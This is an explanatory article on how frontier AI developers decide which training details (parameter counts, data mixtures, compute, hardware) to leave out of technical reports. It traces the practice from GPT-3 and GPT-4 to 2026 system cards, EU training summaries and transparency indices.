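# How frontier AI developers decide which training details to omit from technical reports

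## What did the GPT-4 report leave out, and what reason did it give?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. When they release a model, they usually publish a technical report, which the company writes about its own work and which usually isn't peer reviewed, or a system card (sometimes called a model card), which covers the model's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a 98-page technical report that contained extensive test results but very little about how the company had built the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for the omission, and the debate over what developers withhold has largely focused on those reasons since.

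### The details at issue

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it by showing it enormous amounts of text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The dispute concerns six kinds of facts about training.

- The parameter count is the number of adjustable numerical values in the model, a measure of its size. A reader can estimate from it how much memory the model needs and roughly what it costs to run.
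- The architecture is the layout of the calculations: how many layers there are, how wide they are and how information passes between them. It also settles whether each token uses every parameter or only a part of them (the active parameters), as in a design known as a mixture-of-experts model. Anyone who wants to rebuild the model starts here.
- The data mixture is the list of sources of the training data, with the share each contributes. Readers use it to judge which languages, subjects and viewpoints the model has seen much of, and whether test questions were among the training text.
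- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training took, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It indicates the scale of the effort and, set beside the model's scores, how efficiently the developer turned computing power into ability.
- Hardware means the type and number of chips. Together with the length of the training run, it allows an estimate of cost and energy use.
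- The training method covers the procedure and its settings, from the size of each adjustment to the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Another team would need it to repeat the work.

### What OpenAI had published about GPT-3

Three years earlier, OpenAI had published most of this for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the model has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers, and gives the same figures for seven smaller versions. An appendix lists the training settings, including the 375 million tokens over which the learning rate rose to its full value. The paper names the chip used, the V100, and the owner of the cluster, Microsoft, but doesn't give the number of chips.

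They also published the data mixture as a table:

| Source | Share of the training mix | Passes over the source during training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and WebText2 is a collection that OpenAI made by scraping links. The number of passes over a source depends on how much of the training text it supplied. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens and drew 60% of them from Common Crawl. That 60% is 180 billion tokens, or 0.44 of the 410 billion available from Common Crawl. The same calculation matches the other rows within rounding, except for WebText2, where it gives about 3.5 passes and the paper reports 2.9. Training made more than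 three passes over Wikipedia because Brown and colleagues deliberately sampled more often from sources they thought better. They also described how they filtered Common Crawl. They trained a simple classifier to tell curated text from raw web pages, and each document's score set its chance of being kept.

Because Brown and colleagues disclosed that Wikipedia was in the training data, readers can see why they left out four language-modelling tests whose text came from it. They also disclosed that a bug had made their filter miss some of the test questions they tried to remove from the training data. Retraining would have cost too much, so they published a table of the remaining train-test overlap for each benchmark. However, they described Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora", without naming the books in them.

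Training compute came with its method of calculation, and the method has become a standard rule of thumb. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each token meets each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so it adds 4 operations. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token:

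training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues used the less rounded count of 174.6 billion parameters and got 3.14 × 10^23. The rule is an approximation that ignores attention, the operation by which the model relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total for the models they compared. For a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation uses the number of active parameters.

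The rule matters for secrecy because anyone who knows two of the three quantities can work out the third. If OpenAI had published only GPT-3's compute and training token count, a reader could have divided 3.14 × 10^23 by 6 × 300 billion to get a size of about 174 billion parameters. A developer that wants to keep a model's size private therefore has to withhold the compute or the token count too.

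### Two paragraphs in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI withheld all three for GPT-4. In two paragraphs, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) sets out what the company would and would not describe, beginning with the details it disclosed. GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model, like GPT-3, and was pre-trained to predict the next token. Its training text came from publicly available data, "such as internet data", and data licensed from other providers. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

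In a single sentence of the GPT-4 report, OpenAI declines to give further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. The list ends with "or similar", which leaves it open-ended. OpenAI's stated reason is "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models such as GPT-4.

OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons for the whole list of omissions, without ranking them or saying which applied to which item. A reader cannot tell whether the company withheld the parameter count, or details of the chips and data, because a rival could use the information, because a malicious person could, or both. The safety reason is also loosely worded. It refers to the safety implications of large models, but the decision was about publishing facts about one model. OpenAI did not explain how knowing those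 facts, such as which hardware it used, could help someone do harm, though an explanation may exist for some of them.

OpenAI withheld less about the dataset than the sentence suggests. Elsewhere in the report, it said that the vast majority of the pre-training data ends in September 2021. It also said that it had included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, in the pre-training data.Parts of BIG-bench, a large suite of tests, had got in by accident, and OpenAI dropped BIG-bench from its results. The details about the two benchmarks appeared where readers needed them to interpret a score.

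OpenAI was also fairly open about the safety part of its training method. It described using GPT-4 itself as a classifier, which took one of the model's replies and a written rubric and sorted the reply into a category, such as a refusal in the desired style or a reply with disallowed content. OpenAI then used the classification as an extra reward signal during fine-tuning. The report gives no comparable detail about the main training run. OpenAI did publish graphs to show that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller models, but it set GPT-4's compute to 1 on the horizontal axis, so the graphs don't show how much compute it used.

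OpenAI's documents show the same unevenness over a longer period. Xu and Mustafaraj (2024), in *Tracing the Evolution of Information Transparency for OpenAI's GPT Models*, coded nine documents on the models from GPT-1 to GPT-4, together with the company's usage policies, under nine headings and at three levels of depth. They found that OpenAI had become clearer over time about what its models could not do and what people should use them for, but more opaque about how it developed them.

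OpenAI had already moved in that direction before GPT-4. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole series, points out that GPT-3.5, the model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, never had a main technical paper. Its documentation is scattered across alignment studies, product announcements and model pages, so researchers had to notice for themselves what was missing. For GPT-4, OpenAI listed what it had left out and gave reasons that critics could then dispute.

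### The promise to third parties

In the less-noticed paragraph after the refusal, OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing of its technologies. It also planned to make further technical details available to "additional third parties", who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency". OpenAI thereby acknowledged that withholding details was a loss to science and that outsiders might have useful advice on the balance.

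The commitment was weak because OpenAI did not name any advisers, set a date, or promise to publish or follow the advice. The word "additional" suggests that some outsiders already had such details, but OpenAI did not identify them.

There is no known public record of OpenAI carrying out the plan. A few days after the release, Gizmodo reported the company as saying that it shared some data with outside auditors, but OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's own questions about the decision. The best later check is an index from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores developers on what they disclose. Its May 2024 entry for GPT-4, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI: GPT-4* (2024), gives a score of zero for data size, data sources, training compute, length of development, and the amount and type of hardware. The scorers justified each zero with OpenAI's sentence of March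 2023 and recorded no new disclosure by the company.

Stanford CRFM's standards were modest. It would have accepted a compute figure rounded to one significant figure, and outside access to the training data even if OpenAI vetted every query. It did require a meaningful breakdown of data sources, and it said in advance that "data comes from the internet" or "from licensed sources" would not be enough, which is close to what OpenAI had written. It gave OpenAI credit for what the company had published, such as its use of classifiers and word lists to filter erotic text out of the pre-training data.

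A zero in such an index means that the scorers found no public information. OpenAI could still have kept its promise by briefing advisers privately, since it had said only that it would inform them. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, did test GPT-4 for OpenAI by trying to make it misbehave, but a tester can probe a finished model for months without learning its size or what text it was trained on.

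### Competition now, safety later

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, ranked the reasons for withholding details in an interview with The Verge, a technology news site (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). The report contains no such ranking. In the interview, published on 15 March 2023, the day after the release, Sutskever called the reasons "self evident" and then discussed each in turn.

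On competition, he said that GPT-4 had been hard to develop, that nearly the whole company had worked on it for a very long time, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but that this would change. The models were becoming more potent, and he said that at some point it would be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with them, so it would make sense not to disclose them as their capabilities rose.

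Sutskever had given the same order of priority to another reporter. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, interviewed several OpenAI researchers for *Fortune* on the day of the release. Sutskever told him that OpenAI was withholding details primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and that it did not want commercial rivals to replicate its achievement quickly. He added that limiting information for safety reasons would become important as future models grew more capable.

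The same answer in two separate interviews is good evidence of how OpenAI's leadership explained this decision. OpenAI's chief scientist described competition as the main reason in March 2023 and safety as a lesser one that he expected to grow, so the report's "both" is misleading in giving them equal weight for GPT-4. He did not describe safety as a pretext, and "not yet as salient" leaves room for some concern at the time. He was also a senior figure speaking to journalists, with an interest in how the company looked, so his statements are not a record of how the people inside OpenAI reached the decision.

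Sutskever partly explained which reason applied to which detail. Vincent asked whether OpenAI kept its training data private partly to avoid legal liability, since web text is likely to include copyrighted material. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for "pretty much the same reason" as the number of parameters. Because he had just put competition first, he most likely meant that it explained both omissions. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that its training data contained no pirated material.

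Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, since its founders had written in 2015 that it would "freely collaborate" with others. Sutskever's answer became his most quoted remark: "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if you believe AI will at some point become extremely powerful, it does not make sense to open-source it, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. Open-sourcing a model usually means releasing the model itself, so that anyone can run and alter it. That is a far larger step than printing a parameter count in a report, so an argument against releasing a model is not by itself a reason to withhold the count. Sutskever did concede that if more people studied such models, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good."

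### First reactions from researchers

Most early responses were hostile. Fortune (2023) reported that Walid Magdy, a fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, suggested on Twitter that OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI". Critics had several distinct complaints.

Ben Schmidt, then vice president of information design at Nomic AI, was among the first to post the sentence from the report, and his thread spread widely. Reposting it a week later in *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) argued that people need to know what a model was trained on before they can decide where not to use it, because the training data shapes what the model produces, including its biases. For GPT-2, OpenAI had used upvotes on the discussion site Reddit to find pages of good quality, and for GPT-3 the resulting collection became the standard for filtering Common Crawl. Nomic had mapped an open reconstruction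 of that collection, and Schmidt easily found awful material in it. He could make this criticism because OpenAI had described how it selected data for the earlier models, which it did not do for GPT-4. Schmidt also doubted that competition and safety were the only motives, and pointed to the copyright suits that AI companies were beginning to face.

Other researchers objected on scientific grounds. Anthony Cohn, professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, told IEEE Spectrum that the omissions were "very disappointing" from a scientist's point of view, since others could not build on the work and would find the system harder to test and debug. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that the report looked like an academic paper but lacked the substance. He said a scientific paper gives others a way to check its benchmark results,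 and this one did not. Falcon accepted that a company had every right to withhold such details, but he thought it set a bad precedent and asked how outside researchers could propose fixes when the model went wrong. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had also published a long paper on GPT-4, and in Communications of the ACM the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused both companies of substituting press releases for science.

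Nello Cristianini, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, took OpenAI's side on the commercial point. He told IEEE Spectrum that very few research groups had the money or expertise to build a model of this size even with full instructions, while OpenAI's competitors had both. On that view, publishing the details would have helped competitors a good deal but done little for science. The argument is strong when applied to copying the model. It is weaker against Schmidt, because people can read a list of data sources and notice what is missing without having the resources to build the model.

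Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding the details, though she also saw valid worries about the concentration of power in the field. She objected to individual companies making such decisions. She wanted codified practices and a larger role for independent third parties in judging a model's risks and whether to release it. Under OpenAI's own plan, third parties would only give advice, and OpenAI would choose them.

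## How much do developers disclose now?

William Falcon had warned that OpenAI was setting a bad precedent, and Google followed it within two months. Google's technical report for PaLM 2, released in May 2023, omitted the model's size and architecture. A year earlier, Google had disclosed that the first PaLM had 540 billion parameters and published a table of its data sources. For PaLM 2, it disclosed only that the largest version was much smaller than the largest PaLM and took more compute to train. When Google released the first Gemini models that December, it gave parameter counts for the two versions small enough to run on a phone, but not for the two larger ones.

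Anthropic is not known to have published a parameter count for any Claude model. In March 2024, it described Claude 3's training data as a "proprietary mix". It used the same phrase in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, and said the mix included public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other AI models.

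Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes the training data just as generally. It calls the pre-training data a "large-scale, diverse collection" and lists its contents as web documents, code, images, audio and video. Readers of the GPT-3 paper could work out how many times the model went through Wikipedia during training, but Gemini's list of content types doesn't give enough information to do that.

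### What the newest documents contain

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is very long, but its section on data and training has only three short paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it trained the model on "diverse datasets", which it filtered partly to reduce personal information, and that it used reinforcement learning to make the model reason before it answers. The third paragraph is about comparing test scores with those of earlier models. The section gives no parameter count, token count or compute figure. Within three weeks of the release, OpenAI updated other parts of the card, correcting the model's scores on a health benchmark and clarifying which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

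Developers disclose more about their data in a separate document, the public summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. In the EU's template, they tick a size band for each kind of data, name their main sources and describe how they processed the material. The template has no field for the parameter count or the training compute.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists every kind of data in the top size band: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The text alone is at least 20 times the roughly 500 billion tokens OpenAI had available for GPT-3. However, the top band has no upper limit, so readers can't tell whether the text amounted to 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion.

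OpenAI named only one dataset, Common Crawl. The template asks for the most relevant domain names crawled, but OpenAI listed types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. When asked whether it had commercial licences from rights holders, it ticked "Other" and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives. It was more specific about synthetic data, and named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that had generated it. It also said it had trained the model on data from its other products, such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings. OpenAI dated its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, and didn't explain why.

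Meta disclosed less about Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026 without the downloadable weights it had offered for its Llama models. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Meta claimed more than 10 trillion tokens in each of three categories (text, images and video, and audio) and used the same description for all three. It identified publicly shared Facebook and Instagram posts as a source but named no outside dataset. For the domains it had crawled, it referred readers to a web page about its crawlers.

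Meta has written much more about testing. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concentrates on chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks and loss of human control. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers the next version, is more than 110 pages long.

In its EU summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) said that it crawled data from March 2024 to July 2026 and that its crawlers might encounter "most forms of publicly available online data". The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries by its own method. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the lab gave Anthropic 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness. It noted that Anthropic described no dataset except Common Crawl and didn't list the services that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data.

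In early 2026, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none of these summaries. AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by early August, when it complained in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that in the lab's view needed one and had none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. None of the summaries the lab had graded from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above a C+. Pleias, a small French developer that trains on openly licensed and public-domain text, received an A+ on both measures. Pleias shows that a developer can fill in the template properly, though it has much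 less reason to worry about copyright claims.

Google expanded its documentation a little. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that it contains more essential information than earlier cards, including more about the training dataset. For the next version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* refers readers back to that card for the architecture, data and hardware, which is useful because it tells them the older description still applies.

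xAI's main document on training data is its EU summary for Grok 4.5. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, notes that xAI published it without signing the EU's voluntary code of practice.

The five companies have disclosed the following about these models:

| Model | Parameter count | Training data | Compute or hardware | Lab's grades for the EU summary (transparency, usefulness) |
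|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | No known figure | More than 10 trillion text tokens; Common Crawl is the only named dataset | More than 100,000 GPUs; no known compute total | C+, D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | No known figure | Common Crawl is the only named dataset | No known figure | C, D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | No known figure | More detail than earlier Gemini cards | Model card covers hardware; no known compute total | C+, C |
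| Muse Spark (Meta) | No known figure | More than 10 trillion text tokens; includes public Facebook and Instagram posts | No known figure | C, D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Not part of the EU template | EU summary available | Not part of the EU template | C, C |

OpenAI refused to describe its hardware in 2023, but it said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. To calculate training compute from that number, a reader would also need the type of chip, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that OpenAI used. Companies also have a commercial motive to publicise the size of their computing sites, so the figure is weak evidence of a more open policy.

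Unlike the GPT-4 report, OpenAI's section on Astra's data and training doesn't list what the company is withholding or cite competition or safety as a reason. Sutskever had predicted that safety would become a stronger reason for secrecy as models grew more capable. OpenAI could easily have cited it for Astra, which it rates as its first model with a Critical level of cybersecurity capability. Meta's EU summary for Muse Spark gives no reason for its omissions either. Anthropic's word "proprietary" suggests a commercial reason without stating one. Google did explain why it was disclosing more about Gemini 3 Pro, saying it hoped the information would give developers "deeper insights".

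TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released in November 2026. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), an Arabic news report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training curves that same month and urged other developers to adopt a common measure of how well their models predict text. A single news report is weak evidence, but if it is right, the curves are more technical than anything in Astra's training section.

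### What the transparency index measures

The best-known attempt to follow disclosure over time is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), the Stanford CRFM index that gave GPT-4 its zeros. The researchers write 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. They gather what a company has made public, or ask the company to submit a report, and give one point for each indicator it satisfies. The company can dispute the result before the researchers publish its total. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the current indicators, 34 of which concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and compute. The rest concern the model itself and what happens after its release.

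Developers get no points for vague answers. One indicator covers the five largest sources of usage data, which is data a developer collects from people who use its products. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* shows a score of zero for Google on this indicator, next to a general description of its pre-training dataset.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
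|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' search of public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies and the researchers' own search for the other 6 |

These averages don't show the trend reliably because the researchers changed what they measured. In 2024, they let companies publish new information in the reports they submitted, and each company did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. These new disclosures account for much of the rise from 37 to 58.

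Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote its indicators and made several of them stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). The other nine companies average about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point fall in the average score since 2024. Five companies from the 2024 edition also dropped out, and the totals don't show how much of the remaining fall comes from the stricter indicators.

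Fewer companies also agreed to submit a report: 74% of those the researchers contacted in 2024, but only 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped, so the researchers compiled their entries. Wan and colleagues found that companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so a lower score may partly reflect less effort, though a company that stops answering questions it used to answer is still disclosing less.

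In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, about twice the compute of GPT-3, and estimated the energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025, it gave none of these figures, although its overall score of 66 points was still among the three highest that year.

Among the larger developers, Meta's score fell 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's fell 14. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, these two ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the indicators for basic model information, which includes size and architecture. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Like the other two companies in the top three, IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may ask for documentation that consumers don't.

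Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. This explanation is a guess about motives, but it fits the scores.

The December 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website in July 2026. It scored companies on models they have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

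Stanford's AI Index 2026, an annual collection of statistics about AI, reports that 80 of 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code. This is a demanding test of disclosure, since OpenAI didn't release the training code for GPT-3 either. A developer could withhold its training code and still publish the model's size, data mixture and compute.

### Two audits of open-weight models

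Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the files show its size and much of its architecture but not its training data or compute. Two audits from late 2026 examined how much the developers of such models document. Neither covers closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model entries from 17 families on 24 indicators from the 2025 FMTI that concern pretraining, the main training run on large amounts of data. Each entry is one release or several variants that share documentation. The 27 entries with open weights but little else met an average of 5.19 indicators, while the 14 whose developers had also published training code and substantial information about the data met an average of 16.07. The difference is partly due to how the entries were grouped, because publishing code and data also counts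 toward the score.

Across 24 comparisons between a release and the one before it in the same family, the total score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Developers lost credit on an indicator 38 times and gained it 28 times. A loss means that the newer model's documents don't meet a requirement that the older model's documents met, not that the developer took the older documents down.

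DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored 6 for three entries in a row and then 5, 4 and 3. Meta's Llama family fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8, but the details Meta disclosed had changed. For the first Llama, Meta named its data sources and gave the share of each. For Llama 3.1, it explained in detail how it had processed the data but didn't restore the list of named sources. The details disclosed can also change among the most open developers. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 had lost three indicators and gained three others.

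The other audit, *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), used a simpler test for each item. It took a random sample of 40 technical reports from the 64 eligible ones linked by a popular open-source software library. Of these 40, 29 state the number of pre-training tokens, 12 state the compute, and two describe the data mixture in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. Only one report gives all three. The sample probably overstates disclosure across the field, because 80 of the library's 171 model designs link to no paper and so could not be included.

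The two audits seem to disagree about compute, since Islam and Zaman gave credit to only two of their 41 entries. This is largely because they used different standards. Türkoğlu counted reports that gave the compute used, while Islam and Zaman also required enough detail about the method and the stage of training. Some developers gave GPU-hours without that detail. The audits agree that data size is the easiest figure to get, and 37 of the 41 entries satisfied Islam and Zaman's indicator for it.

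The finding about data mixtures is the least reliable. Türkoğlu had two AI models read every report and a third settle their disagreements, and no person had checked the results. On the mixture question, the two readers had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For tokens and compute, kappa was at least 0.73. Islam and Zaman also used an AI model for the first reading, but both then checked every entry themselves.

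Türkoğlu proposes that a developer that can't give its data mixture, token count or compute should say which of these it is withholding. OpenAI did better by this modest standard with GPT-4 than with GPT-6 Astra.

Closed models probably do worse than open-weight models in these audits. In the 2025 FMTI, the five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight developers of closed models in every broad area. However, the open-weight developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half.

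### Reports that came late or not at all

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publicly disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses (Fortune, 2025). A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published one a week later.

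Google published a card later that month, but the argument continued. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models. This addressed whether Google had tested Gemini 2.5, but the lawmakers were largely complaining that people had used the model for weeks before they could read the test results. The delay mattered less for training details, because the card described the data in such general terms.

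Google now keeps a public list of its model cards, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which includes a card for Gemini 4 Argon. The list gives the date of each card's latest update, such as 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it doesn't show whether a card was ready when its model came out.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with a blog post and a model card, but without an equivalent of the long research paper it had published about Llama 3 the year before. The card gave parameter and token counts, but the release mainly lacked an explanation of how Meta had chosen the data and trained the models.

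That explanation would have been useful within days, when people disputed Llama 4's results on LMArena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released to the public. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Llama 4 as the model used for Meta's 2025 transparency score, which was about half its 2024 score. With Muse Spark, a year after Llama 4, Meta also stopped disclosing the parameter count.

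## What would a competitor gain from each withheld detail?

A competitor could use a parameter count to estimate what a model costs to run. Each token takes about 2 operations per active parameter. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a model with 70 billion active parameters would need 350 seconds of chip time to process a million tokens, which costs about 19 cents. A model with 280 billion would cost four times as much. The competitor could then subtract this cost from the developer's published price to estimate the profit margin.

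Knowing a rival's profit margin would help a competitor compete on price, since it could tell whether the rival's low price came from an efficient model or a subsidy. The estimate wouldn't help anyone build a better model, and it would be rough because the real cost also depends on how many requests the chips handle at once and how often they sit idle.

Developers are careful with these figures even when they discuss their business openly. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a simplified example of a model that costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the next year. When the host, John Collison of Stripe, suggested that real models earned back their cost in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make any specific claims.

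### How much of a gain came from scale

A competitor that sees a higher test score wants to know whether the developer found a better method or simply spent more. Training compute helps to answer that. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted each score to log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and found that ten times the compute raised it by 0.79. They then expressed any other advantage as the extra compute that would have had the same effect:

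compute factor = 10^(advantage in log-odds ÷ 0.79)

Methods that spread across the whole field, for example, added 0.69 over the period, which is worth 7.5 times the compute.

They also compared the best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute and scored 2.5 higher in log-odds. Scale contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between the two companies' own techniques 0.3. Factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3.

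If that is right, competitors would mostly have learned from OpenAI's compute figure for GPT-4.5 that they should buy more chips. They could hardly have acted on that without the money, and most of them were already buying chips. A low compute figure for a model with a strong score would be more sensitive, because competitors would learn that there was a method worth looking for.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates of size and token count for it and other closed models. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain, but scale still explained most of the progress at the frontier when they left such models out. Competitors can make similar estimates, so an official figure would only make those estimates more accurate.

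### Chinchilla and the value of a published rule

A competitor would gain far more from a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data than from knowing the total compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published such a rule, advising a developer with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers then built increasingly large models and kept training them on about 300 billion tokens.

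DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, corrected the rule two years later. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their three methods was to fit the results to a formula for the model's prediction error, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as the training data increases. With a fixed budget of 6 × N × D operations, a larger model means fewer tokens, so the developer has to find the split that minimizes the sum of these two terms. All three methods showed that model size and data should increase in roughly equal proportion. With ten times the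 compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a model called Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
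| Compute by the 6 × N × D rule | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's actual compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, very close to the figure for Chinchilla, although the rule of thumb makes the two budgets look slightly different. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, an earlier and easier version of MMLU-Pro, more than seven points above Gopher. It also needed much less compute to run because it had a quarter of the parameters.

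A competitor could use the result without repeating any of the 400 runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, OpenAI could have used GPT-3's compute to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, instead of one with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. *EfficientLLM* (2025) summarizes the lesson as "scale model size and data in tandem". Less than a year after the result was published, Meta cited it in its paper on the first Llama models, the 65-billion-parameter version of which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

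DeepMind has since begun to delay some of its papers, and Chinchilla shows what competitors can learn when a lab publishes promptly. But DeepMind had benefited from openness too. It could correct OpenAI's scaling rule only because OpenAI had published it, in enough detail to show that the earlier experiments had used the same number of tokens and the same learning-rate schedule for every model.

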